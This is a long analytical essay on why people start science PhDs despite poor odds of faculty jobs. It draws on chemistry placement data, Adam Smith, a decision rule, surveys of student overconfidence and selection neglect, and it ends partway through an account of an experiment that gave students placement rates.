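# Why aspiring scientists enter careers with poor odds

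## How poor are the odds, and what could explain why people accept them?

A career as a university scientist usually begins with a PhD, a degree earned by doing original research under a professor's supervision. Many people who start a science PhD hope to become professors, but most will not, because in many fields each year's new PhDs far outnumber the open faculty posts. Students still enroll, and many then spend further years in temporary, modestly paid research jobs. Researchers have offered several explanations. Students may overrate their chances or may never have seen the figures. They may care enough about independent research to accept the risk, or the attempt may be a reasonable bet even for someone who will probably fail. People can also choose uncertain work because they want to serve a larger goal. The same questions now arise about newcomers to AI safety research, which aims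 to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

### From PhD to professor

Some of the best figures come from chemistry in the United States, because researchers can trace its graduates into faculty posts more consistently than those of biology or physics. According to *Biased Beliefs and Entry into Scientific Careers* (Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj, 2021), a US chemistry PhD typically takes six years. Graduates who want to run a university laboratory then do one or more postdocs, temporary research jobs in which they publish papers, apply for grants and learn further skills. After that, they compete for a tenure-track job, a faculty post that can become permanent if the university approves their work after some years. Ganguli and colleagues call a direct move from the PhD to a tenure-track job at a research university "essentially unheard of", so a postdoc is compulsory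 in practice.

People can leave this path at any stage. Chemical and drug companies and the government employ many chemistry PhDs, with or without postdoc experience, and some colleges hire faculty mainly to teach. Ganguli and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate that a three-year postdoc cost a scientist about $60,000 in forgone industry pay. They also cite a study of biomedical scientists in which former postdocs gave up more than $200,000 over the first 15 years after the PhD.

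Some PhD students never wanted a faculty post. Fawcett's *More than academia* analyses the answers of 201 PhD students in the UK to a survey that the journal *Nature* ran in 2025. Asked for their most important reasons for enrolling (they could pick several), 71 percent said they wanted to continue in research and 41 percent said they wanted an academic career. When they ranked sectors, 46 percent put academia first and 31 percent industry. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough. A student who enrolled to do research and then moves happily to a drug company has lost nothing by missing a professorship, but a placement rate that covers all graduates groups that student with people who tried for years to get one and failed.

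### Graduates and openings

In 2016 American universities awarded about 2,700 chemistry PhDs, and a list of that year's faculty openings contained 152 tenure-track jobs at research universities. That is one opening for every eighteen graduates, or between 5 and 6 percent. The comparison is rough because the people who fill the openings mostly finished their PhDs two to four years earlier. Ganguli and colleagues therefore also searched the 2015 chemistry faculty of research universities for the names of people who had earned chemistry PhDs between 2008 and 2010, and found around 5 percent of them. Matching by name misses anyone who found a post abroad or in a different kind of department, but it would have to miss a great many people to raise the rate substantially. Rates varied by department, but none placed more than 10 percent of its graduates.

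The figure also depends on which group is counted. Only around a third of chemistry graduate students go on to a postdoc, and nearly all research-university jobs go to people who have done one. So if 5 percent of all graduates get such a job, the rate among those who take a postdoc is close to 15 percent. The odds are therefore better for a graduate deciding whether to accept a postdoc than for a student deciding whether to begin a PhD, but they are poor for both.

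*Faculty Beliefs about the Goals of Doctoral Education in Chemistry* (Nayyar, Donkor and Harshman, 2026) gives newer, more favourable figures of more than 3,350 chemistry PhDs a year and roughly 400 to 600 permanent academic posts, which works out at 12 to 18 percent. This is higher than the earlier 5 percent because it counts more kinds of posts, not because the chances have tripled since 2016. The paper takes its count of posts from a list kept by a blogger who writes as Chemjobber, with help from readers, and the 152 openings of 2016 came from the same community effort. Chemjobber's *The 2025 Chemistry Tenure-Track Faculty Jobs List* (2025) covers tenure-track posts at two-year and four-year institutions in both the United States and Canada. Many of the entries are at undergraduate colleges, and a few are for full professors or department heads, which a recent postdoc could not fill. The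 wider count is useful for someone who would be content to teach at a small college, but the 5 percent is the better guide for someone who wants to lead a research group at a large university.

Hiring within the wider count has been falling. The table gives the number of faculty jobs on each year's list. The 2023 figures come from Chemjobber's *The 2023 Chemistry Tenure-Track Faculty Jobs List*, and the rest come from *The 2026 Chemistry Faculty Jobs List* (Chemjobber, 2026).

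| List | Research/teaching posts | Teaching posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 628 | 83 |
| 2024 (June) | 557 | 86 |
| 2025 (May) | 508 | 100 |
| 2026 (May) | 407 | 106 |

Posts that involve research fell by about a fifth in the last year and by about a third since 2023, while teaching posts rose slightly. The volunteers who compile these lists certainly miss some openings, but those omissions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

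The number of people starting PhDs has also begun to fall. New full-time enrolment in American graduate programmes in science, engineering and health dropped about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025, as Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reported from National Science Foundation data. Doctoral programmes took in 46,264 new full-time students, 9.9 percent fewer than the year before, according to 周 (2026), in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*, a Chinese-language article on the same release. The intake of foreign students on temporary visas fell 16.2 percent, and that of US citizens and permanent residents fell 4.4 percent. These declines will not reduce competition soon, because a student who started in 2025 will look for a postdoc around 2031, and the total number of PhD students in these fields has reached a record of about 315,100.

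Domestic students have remained willing to start PhDs even as places and eventual jobs have become scarcer, so the smaller intake does not appear to mean that the odds have deterred them. The Association of American Universities (AAU) collected figures from 55 of its member universities and found that doctoral admissions fell a further 15 percent in fall 2026, even though domestic applications rose by 3 percent. Applications from abroad fell by 21 percent. The universities had less capacity to support students, so they cut their offers, including those to Americans.

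### Adam Smith on the study of law

The puzzle is much older than the modern PhD. In Book I, chapter 10 of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that pay differs so much between occupations partly because some are far riskier to train for than others. He wrote that a boy apprenticed to a shoemaker will almost surely learn to make shoes, but if his father sends him to study law, the odds are "at least twenty to one" against his ever making a living from it. Odds of twenty to one mean a chance of a little under 5 percent, which is about the rate for chemists.

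Smith then compared the law to a lottery. In a perfectly fair lottery, the winners gain everything the losers lose, so if twenty people fail for every one who succeeds, the one should earn what the twenty would have earned. Lawyers earned far less than that. Smith reckoned that barristers and law students as a group spent much more each year than they made. Able young people still crowded into the profession, and money could not be the reason.

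Smith gave two reasons why people accept poor odds: they want the reputation that comes with excelling at something few people do well, and they are overconfident in both their abilities and their luck. He thought public admiration was part of the reward in such professions, and that in poetry and philosophy "it makes almost the whole". Philosophers had long complained about people's overconfidence in their abilities. Overconfidence in luck had received less notice, but Smith considered it even more common. As evidence, he pointed to lottery tickets, which sold for well above their worth, and to the many owners of houses and ships who did not insure them. He added that hope of success is never stronger than at the age when people choose a profession.

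Smith makes another observation in the chapter that is relevant to science, which is that hunting and fishing are so enjoyable that more people take them up than can live comfortably by them, so those who do it for a living stay poor. Economists now use the term "compensating differential" for the pay that workers give up in return for a feature of the job they value.

Smith had no direct evidence of what law students believed. His examples of lotteries and uninsured ships make it plausible that people are generally overconfident, but they don't show how many students chose law for the reputation it could bring them and how many misjudged the odds.

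### A rule for entering

A simple rule makes it easier to see where the explanations differ. A person should enter a risky career if

p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > A.

Here p is the chance of success and S is the value of succeeding, which for a would-be professor means getting a tenure-track job. F is the value of the fallback career if the attempt fails. C is the cost of trying, mainly the pay given up during training, minus any enjoyment the training brings. A is the value of the best alternative, such as going straight into industry. Value includes anything the person cares about, such as money, freedom and reputation. Economists often model such careers as tournaments, in which many people compete for a few large prizes.

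Rearranged, the rule gives the lowest chance at which entering is worthwhile:

p > (A + C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the alternative is worth 100, the fallback 95 and the faculty post 195, and that the attempt costs 10. The break-even chance is then 15 percent. A student whose real chance is 5 percent ought to stay out, but she will enter if she believes it is 20 percent. Even if she knows it is 5 percent, she will enter if she values the post at more than 395, if her fallback is worth 106, or if she enjoys the years of training enough to more than make up for the lost earnings, which makes C negative. Raising the value of the fallback by 11 has about the same effect as raising that of the post by 200, because she will probably end up with the fallback.

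Each of the usual explanations changes one or more of these terms. A taste for science, meaning the value a person places on choosing problems, publishing and doing basic research, raises S and also lowers C, since PhD students and postdocs already do research. If companies pay well for research training, F is high. Visa rules can lower A for foreign graduates. Ganguli and colleagues note that American universities do not face the same limits on H-1B work visas as private firms, so a postdoc may be the easiest way to remain in the country. Mission motivation, wanting a job because one cares about the goal it serves, can raise S and lower C much as a taste for science does. It can also raise F if someone who misses the intended job can still serve the goal in another, and lower A if the comfortable alternative does nothing for the goal.

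The rule leaves out a student's option to start, learn how good she is, and leave. It treats entry as a single, final decision, so it understates the value of trying.

### Two ways to get p wrong

A student may overestimate her own chance of success for two reasons. She may believe that people in general do better than they do (market optimism), or that she ranks higher among her peers than she does (overplacement). Smith's idea of conceit about one's abilities is close to overplacement. His idea of presuming on good luck fits neither term exactly, because a person can know the market and her own rank and still expect to be lucky.

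Take a department where 5 percent of graduates get a research-university post. An average student there believes that 20 percent do, and puts her own chance at 30 percent. She is 25 points too high. Fifteen of those points are market optimism, and the remaining ten are overplacement. In general, if b is the true share who succeed, m the share she believes succeed, q the chance she gives herself and p her true chance, then

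q − p = (m − b) + [(q − m) − (p − b)].

The first bracket is her error about the job market, and the second is her error about her own standing in it. The errors can offset each other, for example if she overestimates how many jobs there are but underestimates her own talent.

Publishing placement rates may correct market optimism, but a student who learns that only one in twenty succeeds may still conclude that she is the one. To measure the two errors separately, a researcher has to ask students about their classmates as well as themselves, as Ganguli and colleagues did. Even then, a low answer isn't necessarily a sign of modesty, since a student who doesn't plan to apply for faculty jobs will rightly give herself a low chance.

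### What would tell the explanations apart

We can't infer why people accept the odds from how many enter. A student who mildly likes research but overestimates their chances can join the same laboratory as one who knows the odds exactly and cannot imagine doing anything else.

Comparing students' beliefs with placement records shows whether p is wrong, but not whether the error affects their plans. To test that, a researcher can give accurate figures to randomly chosen students and see whether they choose differently from the rest. If they do, mistaken beliefs partly explained their choices. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because students several years into a PhD may find it too late to change course. Ganguli and colleagues ran such an experiment on students already enrolled, and say they would ideally have studied people at an earlier stage.

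People who know the odds and enter anyway, and people who turn down higher pay for a job with more scientific freedom, provide evidence that scientists value research itself. Testing whether good fallback careers explain the choice requires comparing how people who missed a faculty post fare later with how similar people who never started a PhD fare. That comparison is difficult because people who start a PhD differ from those who don't in ability and in what they want. A sense of mission is the hardest motive to isolate, since someone who cares about curing a disease will usually also enjoy the research. One way to distinguish the two motives is to see whether people choose a dull job that would serve the goal better over an interesting one.

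All of these explanations can hold at once, even for a single student, and they may reinforce each other, since someone who badly wants a post has a motive to believe she can get it. An explanation can also be true of a student without determining her choice. A student far above the break-even point could learn the real odds, sharply lower her estimate of her chances and still be right, by her own standards, to enrol. A small correction to any term in the rule would be enough to keep out a student who is barely above that point.

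## How far do PhD students overestimate their chances?

In fall 2017 Ganguli and colleagues asked chemistry PhD students at leading American universities to estimate their chance of getting a tenure-track job at a research university. The average answer was 24 percent, nearly five times the actual rate of about 5 percent. An error of that size could easily lead a student to believe their chance is above the break-even point when it is below it.

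### What the chemistry students expected

Ganguli and colleagues collected the email addresses of 9,141 graduate students from department and laboratory websites at the 54 research-intensive US universities ranked highest for chemistry in the Shanghai Ranking, an international league table. Of these, 1,330 answered the survey, a response rate of 15 percent, or about 18 percent excluding people who had already graduated. With so few responses, the sample may not be typical. Students who want an academic career may have been more willing to answer, and they would also give themselves better odds.

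If every respondent had been right about their own chances, the group would have produced about 320 research-university professors, but at the historical rate it would produce 66. The students overestimated their chances of publishing even more. On average, they gave themselves a 25 percent chance of being first author on a paper in *Nature*, *Science* or *Cell*, the most prestigious science journals, before finishing the PhD. That adds up to 310 papers. Only about one chemistry PhD student in 200 publishes such a paper, so the group was likely to produce six or seven.

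The researchers could later check the publishing forecasts against what the same people did. When the study appeared in a journal as *Chasing the academic dream* (2022), UMass Amherst reported that fewer than 1 percent of the respondents had published such a paper four years on. Some of the first-years would still have been finishing their PhDs, but a few late papers could not bring the rate anywhere near 25 percent. About a third of the students had put their chance below 10 percent, which was plausible. Among those who had put it at 50 percent or more, 4.6 percent succeeded. They were right to think their chances were better than other people's, but their estimates were still more than ten times too high.

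Students did proportionally better with a more common achievement, publishing in one of 11 well-regarded chemistry journals. Close to half were certain they would do this, and around 45 percent of those students did.

### An error about the job market

Ganguli and colleagues also asked students what share of PhD graduates from their own programme eventually get a research-university post. The average answer was 24.5 percent, slightly higher than the chance the students gave themselves. In the notation used earlier, m is 24.5, q is 24, and b and p are both 5, since the true chances of all students must average to the overall rate. Market optimism is 19.5 points and overplacement is −0.5 points, so on average the whole error comes from overestimating the number of jobs.

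Ganguli told the public broadcaster NEPM (*'Overly optimistic'*, 2022) that the result could be seen as "overconfidence or kind of being misinformed". The students' answers about their classmates fit the second description better. Without those answers, the students' average estimate of 24 percent, against a true rate of 5 percent, would have looked like a clear case of students thinking themselves better than their peers.

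The students' estimates varied widely. Slightly under 30 percent said that between 0 and 10 percent of their programme's graduates become research-university faculty, which was essentially correct, because no department had placed more than 10 percent. Another 25 percent answered between 11 and 20 percent, and the remaining 45 percent went higher. The median answer was therefore between 11 and 20 percent, and a minority with very high answers pulled the average up to 24.5. The scale may also have raised the average, because when the true figure is 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, a careless guess can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

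The average overplacement could also be about zero because some students place themselves too high and others too low. A more serious problem is that students who don't plan to apply for faculty jobs lower the average self-estimate, however able they are.

The students put their chance of taking a postdoc at 54 percent on average. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 54 percent were certain to take one, and that the rest were certain not to and gave themselves no chance of a faculty post. For the overall average to be 24 percent, the future postdocs must have put their own chance of a faculty post at about 44 percent. Whether they were overplacing themselves depends on how they rated the classmates who would also take postdocs. If they thought half their classmates would, then their estimate that 24.5 percent of all classmates would get faculty posts amounts to 49 percent of that half, and they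 placed themselves a little below their rivals. If they thought four-fifths would, the figure is 31 percent, and they placed themselves well above their rivals. Ganguli and colleagues did not ask about this, so the averages could hide a good deal of overplacement among the most committed students.

### Who was most hopeful

New students were the most optimistic. Holding gender, nationality and department rank constant, first-years rated their own chances about 10 percentage points higher than students in their fourth year or beyond did, and their classmates' chances 7 points higher. For second-years, the differences were 7 and 5 points. Third-years did not differ clearly from the older students. These figures imply that first-years gave themselves about a 30 percent chance on average, and students near the end of the PhD about 20 percent.

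Part of this is probably learning. Among 316 students who answered again a year later, the average estimate of classmates' chances had fallen by about 4 points. But people decide to start a PhD before they can learn any of this, and even students about to graduate put their own chances at about four times the true rate.

Foreign students also rated their own chances about 8 points higher than domestic students did, and their classmates' chances about 4 points higher. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that foreign applicants face tougher selection and may be more able on average. That could justify some of their confidence in themselves, but not their higher ratings of their classmates' chances. Women rated their classmates' chances about 2 points higher than men did but gave similar answers about themselves, so among students who rated their classmates' chances equally, men tended to rate their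 own chances higher.

Attending one of the ten highest-ranked departments made no detectable difference to any of the answers, although these students might have had some reason to be more confident. Year of study, nationality, gender and department rank together explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the answers about faculty jobs, so most of the disagreement among students must have other causes.

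Optimism about faculty jobs was weakly correlated with plans to stay in academia. Students who expected 10 percentage points more of their classmates to become faculty rated their own likelihood of taking a postdoc about 2 points higher. Students who want to stay may also persuade themselves that there are jobs, which is one reason Ganguli and colleagues added an experiment to the survey.

### How the benchmark changes the gap

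Ganguli and colleagues asked students for the percent chance that "you will eventually have" a tenure-track position at a US research-intensive university. The comparison with 5 percent is fair only if students answered that question as written. Some may instead have estimated their chance of getting such a position if they tried, which should be compared with the success rate of people who try.

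By the earlier calculation, about 15 of every 100 chemists who do a postdoc get a research-university post. This is close to a national figure in *Shaping the Future of Research*, a paper by junior scientists, according to which fewer than 15 percent of US-trained postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2010 had a tenure-track post within five to seven years of the PhD. (That figure isn't limited to research universities, so it is a loose check.)

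Many postdocs are not trying to become professors either. In *Why pursue the postdoc path?*, Sauermann and Roach (2016) found that only 51 percent of postdocs outside the life sciences said they had started mainly to get a tenure-track job. If that holds for chemistry, and if all 15 posts went to those 51 of every 100 postdocs, someone who sets out to become a professor has a 29 percent chance. This is an upper limit, since some posts surely go to people who began a postdoc for other reasons. Still, a student who meant "24 percent if I really try" may not have been overoptimistic.

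The odds also vary with where people do their postdoc. *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars* reports that 37 percent of one group of postdocs at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) obtained faculty positions. UCSF is one of the best-funded biomedical institutions in the United States, and the paper predicts lower rates at less elite places.

Students may also have had a wider range of jobs in mind. The question specified research universities, but the label beside the answer slider mentioned only a tenure-track position in the US. A student who went by the label could have included teaching colleges. *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record* estimates that 23 percent of chemistry PhDs hold a tenure-track faculty position five to six years after graduating, while the comparison of all advertised posts with new PhDs gave 12 to 18 percent.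 Ganguli and colleagues' tracing of graduates missed posts that were abroad, in other departments, or taken up after 2015. Some students may have counted jobs abroad, even though the question was about the United States.

The table compares the average answer of 24 percent with each benchmark.

| What the student may have estimated | Actual rate | Error in the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Research-university post, all graduates | 5% | 19 points too high |
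| Research-university post, graduates who take a postdoc | 15% | 9 points too high |
| Research-university post, postdocs who set out to get one | at most 29% | at most 5 points too low |
| Any tenure-track post, all graduates | 12–23% | 1–12 points too high |

The answers about classmates are harder to explain away. Ganguli and colleagues asked what share of all graduates from the programme obtain a research-university post, so it makes no difference how many of them try for one. The estimate of 24.5 percent could be close to the truth only if most students ignored the question's wording and counted posts at teaching colleges too. Their publishing forecasts were also much too high, and no such confusion was possible there. The students therefore probably overestimated how many jobs there are, but a fivefold error is the top of the plausible range.

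If students did answer the question about themselves literally, they somewhat overestimated their chance of taking a postdoc and greatly overestimated their chance of getting a faculty job after one. They put their chance of a postdoc at 54 percent, but 34 percent of the respondents whom Ganguli and colleagues traced after their expected graduation had started one. They put their chance of a faculty job at 24 percent, which implies a 44 percent chance of getting the job once in a postdoc. That is higher than the rate at UCSF and about three times the rate for chemists.

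### Postdocs know the market better

Sauermann and Roach found that postdocs in the biological and life sciences, by contrast, knew the odds in their field well. They surveyed PhD students at 39 American research universities in 2010 and again in 2013, when many had become postdocs. They asked the postdocs what share of PhDs in their field hold a tenure-track position five years after graduating. The average estimate in the biological and life sciences was 14.75 percent, close to the official figure of 14.3 percent published in 2012. A later official figure was lower, at 10.6 percent, so the postdocs' knowledge was slightly out of date.

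They then asked the postdocs who wanted faculty jobs to estimate their own chances. Even after allowing for the fact that people who pursue such a job are more likely to get one than the average graduate, they found signs of overconfidence among life scientists, but not among chemists or physicists. Unlike the chemistry students, the life scientists knew how scarce the jobs were but overrated themselves.

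The two studies are consistent with each other. The postdocs had spent more years in the field, and the chemistry students were already becoming less optimistic as they progressed. Sauermann and Roach's question was also easier to answer accurately. It covered all tenure-track posts and specified a date, five years after graduation, whereas Ganguli and colleagues asked what would happen "eventually".

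The wording of a survey question can greatly affect how optimistic students appear. In *The declining interest in an academic career*, Roach and Sauermann (2017) also followed 854 students in the sciences, engineering and computing from the first or second year of the PhD to the fourth or fifth. They asked how likely it was that a PhD in the student's field "can find" a research-oriented faculty position. The average answer was 49 percent early in the PhD. Three years later it was 34 percent among those who still wanted an academic career and 29 percent among those who had lost interest. Some of the difference from the chemistry survey must come from the mix of fields, but "can find" also invites people to imagine a graduate who tries hard for a faculty job, and most graduates don't. A reader who saw only the 49 percent would think students far more deluded than would a reader who saw only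 the postdocs' 14.75 percent.

Roach and Sauermann also asked the 854 students to rate their research ability against their peers from 0 to 10, with 5 as average. The mean was 6.2 early in the PhD and 6.6 later. If the students compared themselves with people like the other respondents, they overrated themselves on average, but not by much.

### Economists who ranked themselves

Economics gives the clearest evidence of overplacement, because researchers there asked people to rank themselves. *Is it all worth it?* (Helppie McFall, Murray-Close and colleagues, 2014) surveyed new PhDs as they entered the academic job market. In 2009–10, the researchers asked candidates to imagine their department's placements over the previous five years, ranked by impressiveness, and to say where their own job would fall. More than 80 percent expected to be in the top half.

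Although only half of a group can finish in its top half, more than half can correctly expect to. Suppose eight candidates in ten each have a 60 percent chance of finishing in the top half, and the other two each have a 10 percent chance. The chances add up to five places out of ten, as they must, yet eight candidates are right to expect a place. The answers therefore don't prove that 30 percent of the candidates were mistaken. Such a split would require a few candidates who know they will do badly and a large majority with slightly better than even chances. Helppie McFall and colleagues regard the answers as unrealistically optimistic, and they are probably right, but the excess optimism is smaller than it looks.

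The candidates' expectations also partly predicted how they ranked. On average, a candidate who had expected to rank ten places higher out of a hundred than another ended up about five places higher, and expected rank accounted for 23 percent of the variation in actual rank. These candidates faced much better odds than chemists do, with an average of three job offers each.

In *Career expectations and outcomes*, Helppie-McFall, Parolin and Zafar (2025) compared what candidates from the 2008 to 2010 job markets had expected with their public job histories and publications through 2022. Women had been about 10 percentage points less likely than men to expect to get tenure or to publish regularly, and the gap in outcomes was very similar. Men and women therefore made about the same average error, so the men were not much more overconfident than the women. Expectations also predicted outcomes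 equally well for both sexes, and differences in expectations accounted for about 19 percent of the gap in tenure and 13 percent of the gap in publications.

A matching gap would appear whether everyone was right or everyone was too hopeful by the same amount. The economists' results do show that career expectations help predict who will do well, as the chemists' publishing forecasts did. Someone who thinks her chances are above average has some reason to think so, even if her estimate is far too high.

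### What people remember expecting

Asking people years later what they had expected is much less reliable. Menard (2025), in *The systemic marginalisation of long-term casualised researchers in UK higher education*, surveyed 179 researchers who had spent at least eight years on insecure contracts, nearly all at research-intensive British universities. When asked what position they had expected, at the start of their careers, to hold by now, 48 percent chose a lectureship, usually the first permanent academic post in Britain. Menard compares this with an estimate that 12 percent of early-career researchers get a permanent academic job.

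The two percentages measure different things. The 48 percent is the share of people who expected a lectureship, and the 12 percent is a person's chance of getting a permanent job. If a hundred people each had a 12 percent chance and knew it, none of them would expect to succeed, so the right comparison could be with zero. On the other hand, the sample leaves out everyone who expected a lectureship and soon got one, and a survey of people whose careers have stalled is bound to include many people whose hopes were disappointed. The 12 percent is also a snapshot from a report that was about 15 years old.

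Memory may also distort these accounts. Researchers who feel cheated by a university may recall having been surer of a post than they were, while others may recall having had doubts all along because that makes the outcome easier to accept. Nobody recorded what these researchers believed when they began, so we can't tell which error is more common. The same limitation applies to the *Early Career Researcher Input to the European Strategy for Particle Physics Update* (2025), a survey of young particle physicists. About half said that before they started they had not known what share of PhDs leave academia.

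The answers about fellowships in Menard's survey are more persuasive. Only 8 percent of respondents had expected to win a fellowship, which pays for a researcher's own independent project, close to the reported success rates of 6 to 8 percent. Poor memory alone would not obviously make people accurate about fellowships but so wrong about lectureships. Menard suggests that the difference arises because researchers work alongside many people who have failed to win fellowships, whereas all the permanent academics they know succeeded in getting permanent jobs.

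### Entering a contest of skill

Overplacement can also arise when people misjudge whom they are competing against. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, 1999) showed how in a laboratory experiment. Players decided whether to enter a market with room for only a limited number of winners. The experimenters ranked the entrants at random in some rounds and by their performance in a test of skill in others. High-ranked entrants made money and the others lost it, so total profit fell as more players entered.

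More people entered when the ranking depended on skill than when it was random. According to Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, entrants as a group made an average profit of $16.87 a round with random ranks and lost money in 6 percent of rounds. With ranks based on skill, they averaged a loss of $1.56 a round and lost money in 42 percent of rounds. Some players had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, explains that these players seemed to forget that the others had volunteered for the same reason and also thought they were good. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect".

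It is unclear how general the effect is. Danková and Servátka (2019) point out in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* that most of the original sessions included only men, and they repeated the experiment with men and women in every session. Their first results only partly reproduced the main finding. Collins also describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy to compete in and too few entered those that looked hard.

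Reference group neglect could mislead a scientist about her prospects. Suppose the best 33 of a department's 100 graduates take postdocs. The student ranked 15th has spent six years being better than 85 percent of her classmates. Among the 33 who continue, she is about average, and her rivals from other departments have similar records. If she judges her prospects by her standing in the PhD programme, she will overrate them, even if she knows exactly how many jobs there are.

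This fits the life-science postdocs, who knew the market and were still too confident, and perhaps the economists, but not the main result of the chemistry survey. Camerer and Lovallo's players misjudged their own rank even though they knew how many could win. The chemistry students on average rated themselves no higher than their classmates, but misjudged how many graduates become professors. Moore's result may help to explain why they didn't rate themselves higher, since becoming a professor probably looks hard even to someone who thinks that one graduate in four manages it. Reference group neglect could still affect the students most set on a faculty career. Ganguli and colleagues asked them to compare themselves with everyone in their programme, most of whom will never compete with them for a job.

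## Why are the odds so little known, and does learning them change anyone's plans?

The chemistry students were wrong mainly about the job market, and a department could correct that error by publishing how many of its graduates eventually got faculty jobs at research universities. Before running their survey, Ganguli and colleagues looked for placement data on the websites of 56 American chemistry departments, checking the main pages on graduate study, student handbooks, career pages, alumni profiles and news. On 70 percent of the sites they found nothing about where graduates had gone. Most of the other departments named a few institutions that had hired their graduates, or gave totals for broad industries. Princeton's department listed its graduates with the position each took at the end of the PhD. But chemists almost never go straight from a PhD to a research-university faculty job,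 so applicants could not tell from that list how many graduates eventually got one.

### Records that stop too early

National statistics don't fill the gap. The UK's official Graduate Outcomes survey contacts people only once, 15 months after they finish a degree, as Fawcett points out. Many scientists are in their first postdoc by then, so a future professor and someone who will leave research two years later look the same in the data. A US survey follows PhDs in science, engineering and health every two years, and its results are public. An applicant can use it to see how a whole field is doing, but not how people from the department she is considering have done.

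Universities can trace their graduates. Fawcett describes a faculty at KU Leuven in Belgium that found the current jobs of 96 percent of those who took PhDs there in psychology and education between 2002 and 2021. A quarter were professors. Surveys that depend on former students replying are less reliable. Of the former British Academy postdoctoral fellows who answered a 2024 survey, 93.6 percent worked in higher education or academia, but fellows who had left were probably less likely to answer. Placement rates from AI safety fellowships can have the same flaw. At other universities, knowledge of graduates' careers is informal. One university careers professional told Fawcett that much of it "sits inside a single person's head", and the university loses it when that person leaves.

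Ganguli and colleagues think it would cost departments little to collect and share placement data. But departments may have little reason to hurry. Sauermann and Roach point out in *Science PhD Career Preferences* (2012) that professors need graduate students to do much of the work in their laboratories, and that fewer students might enroll if applicants were better informed.

### What supervisors encourage

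A student can also ask her supervisor, who has been through the academic job market. In 2010 Sauermann and Roach surveyed 4,109 PhD students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics at 39 American universities. Students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much their laboratory or department encouraged or discouraged various careers. Far more students chose "strongly encouraged" for a research career at a university than for any other path. This was true even in chemistry, where many students want to work in industry and many end up there. The imbalance was greatest in the life sciences, the field with the smallest share of graduates in tenure-track jobs.

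Many students said that their department neither encouraged nor discouraged careers outside academia. Sauermann and Roach note that some of these students' supervisors may discuss such careers without taking a side, while others may never bring them up.

In *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics*, 33.8 percent of PhD students ranked research careers highest for themselves, but 78.9 percent thought their advisor would rank research highest for them. The second figure records what students believe about their advisors, who might describe their own views differently. Advisors who favor research careers may not be acting in their own interest. Sauermann and Roach suggest that they may recommend the academic path because they chose it themselves and know less about the alternatives.

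A student may mistake encouragement for a forecast. If everyone around her talks as though a faculty job is the natural next step, she could reasonably conclude that a good share of people get one.

The UK students in *Nature*'s 2025 survey, whose answers Fawcett analysed in July 2026, got little help with careers outside academia. Only 27 percent of the 201 agreed that their supervisor had useful advice on such careers. A third were dissatisfied with their career guidance, although slightly under half were satisfied. Forty-two percent agreed that their supervisor made time for frank conversations about their career, while 35 percent disagreed. Few supervisors seemed hostile to other careers, since only 10 percent of students disagreed that theirs was open to the idea. Specialist help was scarce too. Fawcett cites a 2020 estimate of one dedicated postgraduate careers adviser for every 3,000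 PhD students.

These students knew that jobs were hard to find. When asked what worried them about life after the PhD, 52 percent chose a lack of research jobs, the most common answer. But 38 percent also said they lacked data on the career paths of previous graduates from their programme. Without that data, a student can know that the job market is difficult but not whether one graduate in four succeeds or one in twenty.

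### The graduates a student never meets

Students with no figures have to judge the odds from the people around them. A PhD student's supervisor has a faculty job, and so do her lecturers, most of the speakers at her department's seminars and many of the scientists whose papers she reads. Former students who went to work for a drug company seldom come back to visit. If she treats the careers she can see as typical, she will overestimate the odds, a mistake called selection neglect.

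The error can easily be large. Suppose that 5 of a department's last 100 graduates became professors. A new student hears about all 5, because they publish and speak at conferences, but about only 16 of the other 95. Professors then make up 5 of the 21 graduates she knows of, or 24 percent, which happens to be the average answer in the chemistry survey.

More generally, let p be the true share of graduates who become professors, and let r be the chance that she hears of someone who left, relative to the chance that she hears of a professor. The share of professors among the graduates she knows of is then

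p / (p + (1 − p) × r).

An aspiring scientist who judges her odds by the graduates she knows will get the right answer if they are a fair sample. But if 5 percent of graduates succeed, and she is one-sixth as likely to know a graduate who didn't succeed as one who did, she will put the odds at 24 percent. She could correct the mistake by asking how many people graduated in all and where the rest went, but it may not occur to her that anyone is missing from her sample.

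Nobody recorded whom the chemistry students knew, so the example shows only that selection neglect could account for the whole error. Selection neglect would help explain why first-year students, who have watched fewer people finish and leave, were the most hopeful. It also fits Menard's account of why British researchers were realistic about fellowships but not about lectureships.

In *Everyday Econometricians* (2024), Kai Barron, Steffen Huck and Philippe Jehiel tested the idea with a laboratory investment game. Players decided whether to invest in a project after seeing a private signal of how good it was. They could also see the results of projects that others had carried out, but learned nothing about projects that others had turned down. People mostly invest when their own signal is encouraging, so the completed projects were better than projects in general. Players tended to treat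 them as a fair sample without allowing for this, so they became too optimistic and invested too much.

The game differs from a chemistry department. Its players could see projects that had gone ahead and failed, whereas a PhD student doesn't see the people who tried for a faculty job and didn't get one. That should make her error worse than theirs. But unlike the players, she has years to ask questions and a strong interest in the answer.

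### Giving students the placement rates

If missing information is the problem, supplying it should change what students believe and perhaps what they do. Ganguli and colleagues tested this on respondents to their 2017 survey. They sorted the departments into groups of three with similar rankings. In one department in each group, every respondent received a thank-you email with a link to placement rates. In another, the control, nobody received an email. In the third, the researchers assigned students individually to different messages as a pilot for another study. The main analysis compares only the first two sets of departments.

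The link led to a website, built for the experiment, with a table showing what share of each department's graduates had become faculty at research universities. At least 35 percent of the students who received the link visited the site, compared with about 1 percent of the control group. The 35 percent includes only visits whose source the researchers could trace, and counting the rest would raise it to about 65 percent.

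A year later, the researchers repeated their questions. About 38 percent of the original respondents answered, including 347 in the two groups of departments, and most of the comparisons use 316 of them. To find out who had taken a postdoc without depending on replies, the researchers searched online for 455 students who had expected to graduate between 2017 and 2020.

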